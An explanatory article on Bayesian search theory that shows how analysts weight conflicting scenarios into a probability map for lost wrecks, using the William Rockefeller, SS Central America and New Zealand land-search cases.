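# Estimating where a one-off event happened by weighting scenarios with subjective probabilities

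## The problem and the method in outline

Bayesian search theory applies probability to the search for lost objects. Search planners use it to turn what they know about a loss into a probability map of the object's location, which they update after each unsuccessful search. When the evidence conflicts, analysts sort it into scenarios, each a self-consistent account of how the loss happened. For each scenario, they work out where the object would be if that account were true. They then average the results, giving more weight to the scenarios they find more believable. The weights are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief expressed as numbers that obey the rules of probability.

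*Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Stone, 2017) lists the evidence available to those searching for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Radar last located the aircraft at 18:22 UTC, heading roughly northwest. For about six more hours, it kept exchanging short automatic signals with a satellite. The delay of each signal gives the aircraft's distance from the satellite, which places it somewhere on a wide ring on the Earth's surface. The flight paths that analysts fitted to the signals turned south. Some 500 days after the loss, a movable part of the wing turned up on Réunion Island, about 2,200 nautical miles from the area where ships were searching the seabed. The official search ended in January 2017 without finding the wreck.

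Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) point out that probabilities defined as relative frequencies do not apply to such an event, because there are no repetitions to count. Searchers must still decide where to send their ships without those frequencies.

### Dividing the hours

A planner first divides the area where the object could be into a grid and gives each cell j a probability p(j) of containing the object. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the prior, which is the distribution before any searching.

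The planner also needs the detection probability, which is the chance that a search finds the object if the object is in the area searched. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the example of an aircraft looking for an eight-person liferaft at sea in clear daylight, flying parallel tracks three nautical miles apart at 120 knots and 500 feet. The detection probability might be 75%. The chance of finding the raft is the detection probability multiplied by the chance that the raft is in the area. If that chance is only 10%, the flight has a 7.5% chance of success.

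Detection probability rises with effort, so write b(j, z) for its value after z hours in cell j. A plan that gives z(j) hours to each cell finds the object with probability

D = b(1, z(1)) × p(1) + b(2, z(2)) × p(2) + … + b(J, z(J)) × p(J)

where J is the number of cells. The search problem is to divide a limited stock of T hours among the cells so that D is as large as possible.

A single best guess about the location is not enough to plan a search well. Suppose the target is in cell A with probability 0.6 or cell B with probability 0.4, and there are 20 hours to spend. Searching the correct cell for z hours finds the target with probability 1 − e^(−z/10), so the first ten hours give a 63% chance of detection and each further hour adds less. This exponential form is standard, and Frost and Stone (2001), in *Review of Search Theory*, describe it as typically a lower bound on what a systematic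 search achieves. A planner who knows only that A is more likely spends all 20 hours there and succeeds with probability 0.52. The best plan spends about 12 hours in A and 8 in B, and succeeds with probability 0.64. It starts in A. After about four hours, another hour would add as much to the probability of success in B as in A, so the plan splits the remaining time equally between them.

If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, the best guess is still A, but B becomes worth a visit only after 22 hours rather than four, so a 20-hour search should stay in A.

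The same dependence appears in the first problem of this type that anyone solved in full. Bernard Koopman, the mathematician who gave search theory its first coherent form, took an object whose position follows a circular normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve, with standard deviation σ around a last fix. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, sets out the solution for exponential detection. All the effort goes inside a disc centred on the fix, most densely at the middle, and the radius r of the disc satisfies

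r² = 2σ√(RT/π)

where R is the area that the searchers effectively sweep in an hour. The disc grows slowly: doubling its radius takes sixteen times the hours. If the search goes on until it succeeds, the expected time to find the object is 6πσ²/R, so a fix that is twice as uncertain means a search four times as long. The best guess supplies the centre of the disc and nothing else.

### After a search that finds nothing

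Most searches of a cell fail, and a failure is evidence. Suppose a cell has prior probability p and the searchers cover it with detection probability d. They come back empty-handed in two cases. Either the object is in the cell and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or it is somewhere else, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd. Bayes' rule divides the probability of each surviving possibility by that total:

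searched cell: p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

any other cell, with prior r: r / (1 − pd)

The result is the posterior, the distribution after the new evidence, and it becomes the prior for the next search.

In the example with A and B, the prior probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. If the searchers cover A with a detection probability of 0.75 and find nothing, A's weight falls to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, while B's stays at 0.40. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.55, gives posterior probabilities of 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. B is now the more likely location, so the searchers should spend the next hours there.

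The U.S. Coast Guard uses the same figures, a 60% chance that the object is in the area and a 75% chance that the search would detect it there, but leaves the area's remaining probability at 15% without rescaling. The missing 45 points are the probability that the search would have found the object by now, and planners want to keep track of that running total. If it gets very high and the wreck still hasn't been found, the searchers may be looking in the wrong place, and the Coast Guard advises going back over the evidence. Bayes' rule, however, requires rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

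The result depends heavily on d. If d had been 0.3, A would have kept 0.42 against B's 0.40, and after rescaling A would still lead by 0.51 to 0.49. Stone and colleagues point out that planners must often estimate d subjectively too, because nobody has tested the sensor against the object in question.

### Where the prior comes from

The theory described so far takes the prior as given, as theorists mostly did for its first two decades. Work began in 1942 in the U.S. Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, in response to German submarines in the Atlantic. Koopman joined the group in 1943 and, with a few colleagues, compiled its results in a classified 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. A decade later he published the theory openly in three papers, the last of which, Koopman (1957), *The Theory of Search*, deals with how to distribute the effort. Abraham Charnes and William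 Cooper worked out in 1958 how to divide hours among separate cells, and de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended Koopman's results beyond exponential detection. These researchers all assumed that the object's position had a known distribution, such as a bell curve around a navigational fix. Planners had no such simple starting point in two later Navy searches. In 1966 Henry Richardson used a computer and several scenarios to map the likely positions of a hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the sea off Palomares, Spain. Two years later the submarine USS *Scorpion* failed to return, and Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, describe a prior based on nine scenarios, each with a "credibility weight".

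Those searches did not settle how to build a prior. Twenty years after Palomares, Richardson wrote that the field still lacked systematic methods for constructing one from conflicting subjective opinions. But the searches did leave a formula for combining scenarios, and the Coast Guard later built the same scheme into its planning software. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, by Kratzke, Stone and Frost, describes how the user gives each scenario a weight, with the weights adding to 1, and how the weighted scenarios form the prior.

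The formula is short. Suppose the analysts have K scenarios. Write wₖ for the scenario weight, the probability that scenario k is what happened. Write fₖ(x) for the scenario distribution, which gives the probability that the object lies in cell x if scenario k is true. The prior is then the mixture

P(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … = Σ wₖfₖ(x)

with the sum running over all K scenarios. It follows from the law of total probability. If exactly one scenario is true, the event "the object lies in x" breaks up into K separate events: the object lies in x and scenario 1 happened, the object lies in x and scenario 2 happened, and so on. No two of these can occur together, so their probabilities add. Each has probability wₖ × fₖ(x), the chance of the scenario times the chance of the location given the scenario. For a continuous stretch of sea the argument is the same, with probability densities in place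 of cell probabilities.

The condition that exactly one scenario is true can fail in two ways. Two scenarios might both be true, such as "a fire broke out" and "the navigator made an error". The sum would then count their overlap twice, so the analysts would have to redefine the scenarios to exclude each other. Alternatively, all the named scenarios might be false. To allow for this, their weights should sum to less than 1, with the remainder going to a catch-all scenario in which none of them is true. Analysts who make the named weights sum to exactly 1 are assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that their list is complete.

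### An example on a line

Suppose a wreck lies along a straight line. Under scenario A, its position is normally distributed with mean 10 km and standard deviation 2 km. Under scenario B, it is normally distributed with mean 30 km and standard deviation 4 km. The analysts give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4.

The mean of the mixture is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18, but kilometre 18 is a very poor place to look because it lies in the near-empty gap between the mixture's two humps. The two-kilometre strip from 17 to 19 holds about 0.1% of the probability, while strips of the same width around kilometres 10 and 30 hold 23% and 8%. Searching from 6 to 14 and from 22 to 38 covers 95% of the probability, and the eight kilometres between those stretches hold a little over 2%.

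The formula averages distributions, not positions. If an analyst instead drew one position independently from each scenario and added 0.6 times the position from A to 0.4 times the position from B, the result would also have a mean of 18, but a standard deviation of only 2. This would confidently place the event in the one stretch that both scenarios nearly rule out. To draw from the mixture correctly, the analyst first picks scenario A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, then draws a position from that scenario alone.

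The spread of the mixture has two sources, and the law of total variance separates them. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of the scenario means around the overall mean:

within scenarios: 0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 4² = 8.8

between scenarios: 0.6 × (10 − 18)² + 0.4 × (30 − 18)² = 96

The total variance is 104.8 km², so the standard deviation is about 10.2 km. About 92% of the variance comes from the difference between the locations the two scenarios imply, and 8% from the uncertainty that would remain about the wreck's location if the analysts knew which scenario was true.

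That split affects which information is worth gathering. If better data on winds and currents halved the standard deviation under both scenarios, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 10.2 km to 9.9 km. Evidence that ruled out B would reduce it to 2 km. When scenarios lie far apart, as they do here, modest evidence about which one is true can help the search more than a much more precise estimate within either scenario.

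A failed search can supply such a clue. Suppose searchers cover the stretch from 6 to 14 with a detection probability of 0.9 and find nothing. That result had a probability of 0.14 under A and was practically certain under B. Bayes' rule updates the scenario weights just as it updates the cell probabilities. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the failed search gives 0.6 × 0.14 ≈ 0.085 for A and about 0.4 for B, and rescaling lowers A's weight from 0.6 to 0.17.

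## Sorting conflicting evidence into scenarios

After a real loss, analysts start with reports that disagree about times, positions and causes, not with finished scenarios like the two in the example on the line. They have to sort the reports into what Stone calls "consistent subsets".

The analysts first list the evidence, noting who reported each item and whether that person saw the event or only heard about it. Next, they mark the items that contradict each other. They then build scenarios from items that can all be true together, including as much of the evidence as possible in each. Finally, they work out what each scenario implies about where and when the object was lost.

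The items should be checked together, because they can agree in pairs and still conflict as a set. Suppose one report places a ship at a lighthouse at noon, a second gives its top speed as 10 knots, and a third places its sinking 60 nautical miles from the lighthouse at four o'clock. Any two can be true, but not all three, since the ship would have had to average 15 knots. Dropping one report at a time gives three consistent accounts but only two different searches. Without the top speed or the noon sighting, the wreck lies 60 nautical miles from the lighthouse. Without the report of the sinking, it could lie anywhere the ship could have reached.

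### The evidence on the William Rockefeller

On 28 June 1942 the German submarine U-701 torpedoed the American tanker *William Rockefeller* off Cape Hatteras, North Carolina. The 554-foot ship was carrying about 136,000 barrels of fuel oil to New York. All 50 people aboard escaped, and the burning hull drifted off in the Gulf Stream. Much of the oil may still be inside the wreck. A 2013 report by the U.S. ocean agency NOAA, *Screening Level Risk Assessment Package William Rockefeller*, recommends looking for the wreck whenever other surveys pass through the area.

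The captain, William Stewart, did not see the ship sink. Sunken Ships OBX's *The Sinking of the William Rockefeller* quotes his report, which gives the position of the attack. A Coast Guard patrol boat had landed him ashore by about 5 p.m., and he later learned the ship had gone down at about 11:30 that night. Another Coast Guard vessel had stayed with the wreck in case it could be salvaged. A wartime casualty record, MARAD's *S.S. Wm Rockefeller*, puts the sinking about 11 hours after the attack. Stewart's time and the Coast Guard's probably count as one observation, since he got his from people ashore.

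The other witness was Horst Degen, who commanded U-701. An American bomber sank his submarine nine days later, and the Navy questioned him after his rescue. According to the Office of Naval Intelligence's *U-701 Sunk By US Army Attack Bomber* (1942), Degen said he came back that night, found the tanker still burning and sank it with another torpedo. His claims need some caution, because he also told his interrogators that he had sunk four armed trawlers off Iceland, where British records showed that only two were lost.

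Lining up the times resolves some of the conflicts. The Navy report describes the abandoned ship as "not burning badly", while Stewart remembered a fierce fire, but he also said that the fire grew about 20 minutes after the rescue. A larger apparent conflict, over the date, comes from a difference in clocks. NOAA quotes an account that puts the final torpedo at 05:25 on 29 June, while the Navy says the ship sank at 23:38 on 28 June. That account also puts the first torpedo at 18:16, which American records put at 12:16, so its clock runs six hours ahead. On the American clock, the final torpedo struck at 23:25, 13 minutes before the ship sank.

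Differences between clocks cannot explain one remaining disagreement. Several later histories cite a Coast Guard report that aircraft scuttled the tanker on the morning of 29 June. That cannot be true if the tanker sank before midnight, and Stewart had heard of the sinking by 3 a.m.

An analyst planning a search for the wreck turned this evidence into three scenarios. In the first, weighted at 45%, the tanker burned and sank by itself after a little over 11 hours. In the second, also weighted at 45%, U-701 sank it with a second torpedo after about 12 hours. In the third, weighted at 10%, the Coast Guard scuttled it the next morning. The analyst found Degen's account of a second torpedo the most persuasive, but gave sinking alone the same weight because the two accounts agree on most details. Scuttling got the least weight because it appears mainly in secondary sources.

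### What a list of scenarios has to satisfy

Overlapping scenarios, such as the previous section's "a fire broke out" and "the navigator made an error", distort the mixture. Suppose a fire would have stopped the ship early and an error would have taken it north of its route. If the analysts assign probability 0.3 to a fire alone, 0.5 to an error alone and 0.2 to both, the correct map puts probability 0.3 early on the route, 0.5 farther along and to the north, and 0.2 early and to the north.

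If they instead enter "fire" with a weight of 0.5 and "error" with 0.7, the place that is both early and to the north is counted twice and receives 0.4 out of a total of 1.2. After rescaling, the three places have probabilities of 0.25 (fire only), 0.42 (error only) and 0.33 (both), so the place that needs two separate mishaps is rated more probable than the place that needs only a fire.

Entering one story twice does similar damage. In the example on the line, scenario A had a weight of 0.6 and B had 0.4. Suppose A goes onto the list under two names, perhaps because two books tell the story differently, and the analysts score each entry on its merits. The scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and rescaling gives A's location 0.75 instead of 0.6. Nobody has learned anything new about the wreck. Had the analysts divided A's original 0.6 between the two entries, the map would have stayed the same, because

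w₁f(x) + w₂f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)f(x)

when both entries have the same scenario distribution f. Only the sum of their weights matters.

Scenarios should differ in where they place the object. If two accounts imply the same location, the analysts can merge them without deciding which is true, unless the accounts imply different kinds of wreck. Sonar may be less likely to recognize a hull that broke apart than one that sank whole, so a failed search would count less against the breakup account. The analysts then need to keep the accounts separate to update their probabilities correctly.

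The list of scenarios must also cover all the possibilities. Suppose the analysts believe there is a 20% chance that neither A nor B is true, so their weights should be 0.48 and 0.32. If they leave out the 20% and rescale, the weights return to 0.6 and 0.4, and every place outside both scenarios gets zero probability. A similar error affected the search for the *Titanic*. Early expeditions relied on the position its wireless operators had transmitted as the ship sank, and they found nothing. Robert Ballard concluded that the position was wrong and widened the search area. In 1985 the wreck was found 13 nautical miles from the transmitted position.

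### Two scenarios for one sinking

Two causes on the *Rockefeller* list, sinking alone and the second torpedo, exclude each other, but the evidence for them does not conflict. The Coast Guard saw the ship sink at about 23:38, and Degen said he torpedoed it that night. Both can be true, as the analyst acknowledged by suggesting that observers may have mistaken the torpedo's effect for the ship sinking on its own. Each account should fit as much evidence as possible, so the two reports belong in the same one. The German time of 23:25 is close to the Coast Guard's, which also supports Degen if the German time does not derive from the American record.

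A searcher therefore has two scenarios to consider: the ship sank shortly before midnight, or it sank the next morning. Whether their weights should be 90% and 10% depends on how the analyst reached them. If the analyst judged a sinking before midnight to be 90% likely, splitting that figure equally between two stories did not distort the weights. If the analyst scored each of the three stories separately, the midnight sinking was counted twice. Scoring it once, at 45 against 10 for scuttling, would lower its weight to 82% and raise that of scuttling from 10% to 18%.

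Whether the vessel sank on its own or after a second torpedo also makes little difference to the wreck's estimated position. The table compares this effect with those of other open questions, assuming a drift of 1.5 knots except where the current is in doubt.

| Question | Competing answers | Effect on the wreck's position |
|---|---|---|
| Did it sink alone or from a second torpedo? | 11 h 22 min or 12 h adrift | about 1 nautical mile |
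| Did aircraft scuttle it the next morning? | 23:38 or, for example, 07:00 | about 11 nautical miles |
| How fast was the current? | 0.66 or 1.5 knots | about 10 nautical miles |
| Where did the first torpedo hit? | reports collected by NOAA | up to 15 miles |

A searcher needs to know where the ship began to drift and how fast it drifted, not who sank it. Stewart put the attack at 35°11′ north, while the Navy report puts it ten nautical miles farther south. Scenarios that paired each attack position with a slow or a fast current would have differed far more in the wreck's location than the listed scenarios do.

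### From the scenarios to the map

A Coast Guard specialist simulated the drift with the planning software SAROPS. SAROPS is meant for people and small craft and accepts no vessel longer than 300 feet, so he split the tanker in two in the simulation and combined the results.

He set the current at 0.66 knots until 1 p.m., the June average that a nearby lightship had measured between 1919 and 1928. After that, with the ship in the middle of the Gulf Stream, he set it at 1.5 knots, in line with the drift speed in the Coast Guard's casualty report. The escort's noon log recorded a southwest wind of one to three miles per hour. He ran the simulation three times, with winds of one, two and three miles per hour (0.87, 1.74 and 2.6 knots).

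The three runs used different wind speeds, which mattered little. Even if the hull drifted at a tenth of the wind speed, a high estimate for a laden tanker, the calmest and windiest runs would end only about two nautical miles apart by 23:38. All three runs used the same current, although NOAA had allowed for one to three knots.

The analyst laid the three clouds of simulated positions over a chart that also showed positions from the historical records and a separate drift estimate. A grid over the densest part has 24 square cells, each four nautical miles on a side, and covers 384 square nautical miles. NOAA had estimated that a full search might have to cover about 750 square nautical miles.

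The smaller grid is half the size of NOAA's area because it assumes a slower current and leaves out the sparser parts of the cloud. The analyst did not estimate the probability that the wreck lies inside it, so the two areas cannot be assumed equally likely to contain the wreck. NOAA's area extends 33 nautical miles from the northernmost reported attack, which is how far a ship would drift in 11 hours at three knots. NOAA also warned that 750 might be too small, because in its models oil drifted almost due east rather than northeast along the Gulf Stream.

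The analyst does not seem to have used the scenario weights to make the map. The three simulations differ in wind speed, not in how the ship sank, and the published method has no step that multiplies anything by 45, 45 or 10%. The analyst chose the first six cells to search, covering 96 square nautical miles, by the density of plotted coordinates in them. The percentages were for updating the map if someone searched. The map is therefore not a mixture in the sense of the previous section. Ranking cells by density can also cause another form of double counting, because a position that several sources copied from one another can appear several times.

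Nobody had searched the grid when the analyst published it. *Black Gold in the Deep Blue Sea* (Detlie, 2023), a master's thesis on the same search, describes the wreck's location as unknown, and no report of a find had appeared by early December 2026. The case illustrates how analysts build scenarios, but there is no evidence yet that these scenarios point to the right place.

### Ranking scenarios in New Zealand

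New Zealand's search and rescue body, NZSAR, asks teams to build scenarios in much the same way. NZSAR's *Considering possible scenarios* advises planners to consult people who know the area and what the missing person was doing there. The planners write down the facts and assumptions behind each scenario and consider what evidence would prove or disprove it. Each member of the management team then ranks the scenarios, and the team treats the one with the highest overall ranking as the most likely.

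A team that stopped at ranking the scenarios and searched only the area the top one implied would lose a good deal of useful information, because a ranking does not show how much more probable the top scenario is than the others. A planner needs that margin to decide when to move on to the next area, as the example with cells A and B showed.

The most likely scenario may not point to the most likely place. Suppose a team looking for a missing hiker gives a 40% chance to a fall from a ridge, 35% to getting lost and following a river, and 25% to drowning in that river. The fall is the most likely scenario, but the other two both put the hiker at the river, for a total of 60%. If the two areas are equally large and easy to search, the team should start at the river.

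Adding up several people's rankings can also favor a scenario that most of them think is unlikely. Suppose five planners rank three scenarios. Two are nearly sure of A and rank B second, two are nearly sure of C and rank B second, and the fifth narrowly prefers B to A and ranks C last. B gets the best total, although four of the five think it is unlikely.

NZSAR's fuller guidance, *Land Search and Rescue Response Guidelines* (2020), avoids most of this. It has teams rank scenarios by "proportion based consensus", which suggests that they record the scenarios' relative weights as well as their order. Teams then divide the search area into six to ten regions and assign each a probability according to how plausible the scenarios are. They keep large, low-probability regions on the map if they cannot rule them out. The result is close to a mixture, except that teams judge each region's probability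 instead of simulating it. After a training exercise, NZSAR's *2018 BoP Tauranga Land SAREX May 2018* (2018) recommended displaying the scenario scores so that others could add their own, and reviewing the scores as information came in.

The guidelines also suggest considering, early in a search, the scenario that is most dangerous for the missing person, which is a good reason to depart from the probabilities. A planner might search the river first even if the hut were more likely, because someone in cold water may have an hour to live, while someone in a hut can wait until morning. This reason doesn't apply to a wreck on the seabed, so the planner can go by probability and cost.

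### The catch-all scenario

The three *Rockefeller* weights add up to 100%, which leaves no weight for a catch-all scenario in which none of the named accounts is true. Analysts have to set that weight deliberately, because people tend to underestimate the probability of explanations that aren't listed.

Unlike the other scenarios, the catch-all does not describe what happened, so it does not imply a location, but the analysts must still give it a scenario distribution. A simple choice is to spread its probability evenly over everywhere the object could physically be. For the *Rockefeller*, suppose the catch-all gets 10%, spread over NOAA's 750 square nautical miles, and that the grid lies within that area. Each 16-square-mile cell outside the grid then has a probability of about 0.2%, while cells inside the grid average nearly 4%. The planner would still begin in the grid, but every part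 of NOAA's area would keep some probability.

Land searchers use a related idea, the "rest of the world" (ROW), which means everywhere outside the search area. The NZSAR guidelines tell teams to consider it when they develop scenarios. It differs from the catch-all because it is a set of places, while the catch-all covers explanations missing from the list. A hiker may have had an accident that nobody imagined and still be inside the search area, or may have done exactly what a named scenario describes and left the area. A failed search raises the probability of the ROW, and usually that of the catch-all too.

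A catch-all matters because a probability of zero is permanent. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives each cell x the posterior probability

P(x | evidence) = P(x) × L(x) / Σ P(y) × L(y)

where L(x) is the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the object is in cell x, and the sum runs over all cells y. If P(x) is zero, the numerator is zero whatever the likelihood.

A cell might have a prior probability of 0.001. If a ship then recovers wreckage that would be 5,000 times as probable if the object were in that cell as if it were anywhere else, the cell's weight becomes 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, against 0.999 for everywhere else, so its posterior probability is 83%. If the analysts had given the cell a prior of zero, its posterior would also be zero, and searchers using the map would look elsewhere despite the wreckage. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' name for the advice to assign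 zero probability only to what is truly impossible.

In practice, the analysts would notice that something was wrong and draw up a new prior, but Bayes' rule provides no method for doing so. They would have to judge how plausible the new scenario was before the wreckage turned up, even though they would already know about the wreckage and would probably have written the scenario to explain it. If they raise the scenario's weight because of the wreckage and then multiply by the likelihood of the same find, they use one piece of evidence twice.

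It is easy to assign a location zero probability by accident. A search box with a hard edge does this to everywhere outside it, and so does a rule that the ship drifted "no more than" some distance. For the *Rockefeller*, the analyst thought a drift of more than 25 nautical miles almost impossible. At 1.5 knots, the tanker would have drifted that far by about five in the morning. If the Coast Guard scuttled it later that morning, and the current stayed at that speed, a strict 25-mile limit would exclude the wreck's true position, even though the scuttling scenario has 10% of the weight.

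## Simulating where the object would lie under each scenario

Analysts need a scenario distribution for each scenario before they can add it to the mixture. If a ship sank on the spot where its navigator had just taken a position, the distribution depends only on the error in that position. Most losses are harder to model. When a ship drifted for hours, as the *William Rockefeller* did, analysts must combine the errors in its starting point, the current and the wind. A formula can do this if the errors all follow bell curves and the current is the same everywhere. If the current varies from place to place, or the drift could have begun anywhere in a fishing ground, formulas become unwieldy, so planners simulate the drift instead.

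In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer generates thousands of possible drifts, each with its own randomly drawn starting point, currents and winds. Each simulated drift, called a particle, has a share of the total probability. Together, the particles' end points approximate the scenario distribution.

### Three reports about the *Central America*

The sidewheel steamer *Central America* sank in a hurricane on 12 September 1857 while carrying passengers and gold from California to New York. In 1985 a private group, which later became the Columbus-America Discovery Group, hired Stone to work out where the wreck might lie. In *Search for the SS Central America*, Stone (1992) describes his methods as a mixture of historical, statistical, analytic and subjective.

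Stone listed the evidence about the ship's position in an interview, The Naked Scientists' *How to Find a Sunken Ship of Gold* (2017). The captain, William Herndon, shouted a position to a passing vessel at about six in the evening, two hours before his steamer sank. Other ships had also seen the steamer. At about eight the next morning another vessel picked up survivors, and its position is also on record.

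These reports call for different simulations. From Herndon's position, the analyst simulates the ship's drift forward to the time of the sinking. A sighting by another ship is also simulated forward, but the starting error must include the uncertainty in that ship's own position and in its distance from the steamer. From the rescue position, the analyst simulates the drift backward, because the survivors had floated for about 12 hours by then. Analysts later simulated drift backward from the debris of Air France Flight 447.

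The simulation also needs the time at which each reported position was measured. Herndon shouted his position in the evening, but he had worked it out from the sky at about seven that morning. An analyst who missed this would simulate two hours of drift instead of 13. In a current of 1.25 knots, the simulated wreck would end up almost 14 nautical miles from where it should be.

### Following one particle

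Herndon's fix was 31°25′ north, 77°10′ west. *Searching for the SS Central America*, a programming tutorial based on Stone's later account of the analysis, gives the fix a standard deviation of 0.9 nautical miles in latitude and 3.9 in longitude. The longitude is less certain because it depends on knowing the exact time. The Earth turns through one minute of longitude every four seconds, so at this latitude a chronometer error of about 18 seconds shifts the position by 3.9 nautical miles.

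In *Ship of Gold in the Deep Blue Sea*, Kinder (1998) reports that a former Coast Guard officer told the search team that readings with instruments of that period would be off by no more than four nautical miles. The simulation uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.9 nautical miles, so about 30% of the simulated errors exceed four miles. This treats the officer's figure as a typical error and avoids the hard edge a strict limit would put on the map.

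To start a particle, the computer draws one error from each of these distributions. Suppose the draw puts the ship 0.6 nautical miles north and 2.9 west of the fix. The computer then draws a current and a wind for the first hour and moves the particle by

displacement = (V + γW) × 1 hour

where V is the velocity of the current, W is the velocity of the wind, and γ is the fraction of the wind's speed that the hull picks up. The second term, γW, is the leeway. The tutorial puts γ at about 3% for the *Central America*, from a study of the ship's blueprints.

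Suppose the current is 1.3 knots toward the northeast and the wind blows toward the north at 20 knots. In an hour, the current carries the particle about 0.9 nautical miles north and 0.9 east, and the wind adds 0.6 nautical miles north. The particle is then 2.1 nautical miles north and 2.0 west of the fix. The computer draws new conditions for the next hour, moves the particle again and continues until eight in the evening. If the conditions never changed, this particle would finish about 20 nautical miles north and 9 east of the fix.

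The computer records the end point and starts again with new draws. After simulating 10,000 particles, it lays a grid over the end points and counts how many fall in each cell. A cell that holds 730 of them gets a probability of 7.3%.

The count in a cell varies a little by chance from run to run. If the true probability of a cell is 7.3%, the count in a run of 10,000 particles has a standard deviation of 26, so another run might give 7.1% or 7.5%. A planner can ignore differences of that size. In a cell whose true probability is one in a thousand, the expected count is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3, so the estimate could easily be off by a third. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles.

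### Drawing the mixture directly

Analysts can simulate each scenario separately and take a weighted average of the maps, or they can run one simulation that draws from each scenario in proportion to its weight. With invented weights of 0.6 for Herndon's fix, 0.3 for the rescue position and 0.1 for the sightings, the computer draws 6,000 of 10,000 particles from the first scenario, 3,000 from the second and 1,000 from the third, then counts them all on one grid.

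Suppose a cell has a probability of 10% if the fix is right, 2% if the rescue position is right and zero if the sightings are right. It should receive about 600 particles from the first group, 60 from the second and none from the third. The total is 660 out of 10,000, or 6.6%, which equals 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 0. The same holds for every cell, so the combined cloud of particles is the mixture.

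Drawing particles in proportion to the scenarios' probabilities leaves few for an unlikely scenario. Analysts can instead draw the same number from each, say 4,000, and give the particles different shares of the probability. Each particle then carries 0.6/4,000 in the first scenario, 0.3/4,000 in the second and 0.1/4,000 in the third. Each part of the map shows the sum of these shares rather than the number of particles. Apart from sampling noise, the map is the same, with more detail in the places that only the third scenario reaches. If the analysts later revise the weights, they can recalculate the shares without repeating the simulation.

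### How long an error lasts

The procedure above draws a new current every hour. This is reasonable for gusts and eddies, which come and go, but it represents an analyst's uncertainty about the current poorly, because an estimate that is too low at nine o'clock is probably still too low at ten.

Errors in the estimated current add more uncertainty to the object's position if they persist than if they vary independently from hour to hour. Suppose the current error has a standard deviation of 0.25 knots in each direction. If the hourly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and after 13 hours the position error in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √13, or 0.9 nautical miles. If one error persists for all 13 hours, the standard deviation is 0.25 × 13, or 3.25 nautical miles.

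The table combines these figures with the errors in Herndon's fix but ignores leeway. It gives the probability that the wreck lies in a two-mile square centered on the most likely end point.

| Error in the current | Resulting position error, each direction | Probability of the best square |
|---|---|---|
| New error every hour | 0.9 nautical miles | 11% |
| Four-fifths of each hour's error carries over to the next | 2.2 nautical miles | 6% |
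| Same error for all 13 hours | 3.25 nautical miles | 4% |

All three rows use the same estimate of the current and the same uncertainty about it in any one hour. If an analyst redraws the current every hour, the most probable square is almost three times as probable as it would be if the analyst assumed a lasting error. If the error does last, the search plan based on hourly redraws is too narrow. The middle row is a compromise between these two assumptions. Australian analysts used a similar process in the simulations for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where the aircraft's speed and heading varied at random but tended to return to an average.

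The tutorial redraws the current every hour, and it contains other mistakes that are easy to make. Its code enters 0.9 and 3.9 where the software expects variances, which are squared standard deviations, so the error in longitude shrinks from 3.9 to about 2.0 nautical miles. The code also measures compass directions from the wrong axis, which gives the larger error to latitude. In the 20 starting positions it prints, the standard deviation is about 1.8 nautical miles in latitude and only 0.7 in longitude. The wind in the code averages 0.3 knots, so leeway moves the ship only about a tenth of a nautical mile in 13 hours, even though the ship is in a hurricane. The tutorial does describe its wind and current model as very simplified. Plotting the starting points before running the drift would have revealed the swapped axes.

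Wind took up much more of the real analysis. Tommy Thompson, the engineer who led the search, kept calling Stone in the spring before the first voyage to question the inputs. Kinder reports that Thompson asked what would change if the hurricane had blown at 110 knots instead of 78. With 3% leeway, the stronger wind would add nearly a knot to the drift for as long as it lasted. Thompson also wanted to know how the chopped-down mast, the anchor and a drag sail had affected the ship's movement.

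### The map and the wreck

Stone's finished map was a grid of two-mile squares, each with a number from 0 to 73 that gave its chances in a thousand of containing the ship. The best square had a 7.3% chance. Squares marked 0 had a nonzero probability of less than one in a thousand. NUMA (2015), an organization that looks for shipwrecks, gives the map's area as 1,400 square miles, or about 350 squares, so the best square had roughly 25 times the average probability.

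Mike Williamson, who ran the sonar survey, designed track lines through the most probable squares. The survey began in June 1986 with forty days at sea, but lost 11 of them almost at once to weather and faulty equipment. By the end of the month, the towed sonar had passed through every high-probability square and recorded what looked like a sidewheel steamer where four of them met. Williamson wanted to prepare for camera work on it, but Thompson first sent the ship to survey the edges of the map, where each square had only a few chances in a thousand of containing the wreck.

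The steamer was the wrong ship. According to Bob Evans (2026), the geologist on Thompson's team, in *Treasure Talk with Bob Evans, Episode 12.1*, the team went back with better cameras in 1987 and found a burned-out hulk. Its collapsed sides had cast a shadow like a paddlewheel on the sonar image, and a loop of anchor chain had looked like two masts.

The sonar had also recorded the *Central America* in 1986. Its operators had dismissed the image as a large geological feature, but Evans suspected they were wrong. In the next installment, *Treasure Talk with Bob Evans, Episode 12.2*, he describes the third season at sea, when the team towed a camera over the site on 11 September and saw a huge paddlewheel frame. The engines had inclined cylinders, which ruled out the two other ocean-going sidewheelers lost in deep water in that region. A bell carried the name of the ironworks that had built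 the *Central America*'s engines.

The wreck lay inside the area that the map had led the team to survey, but it was not the target in what Evans calls the map's "bullseye". This supports using the map to choose a region more than to rank individual squares. The target's promising location had also made a bad identification easier to believe. The team had good reason to look first where the map showed the highest probability, but it could not determine from the location which of several old wrecks it had found.

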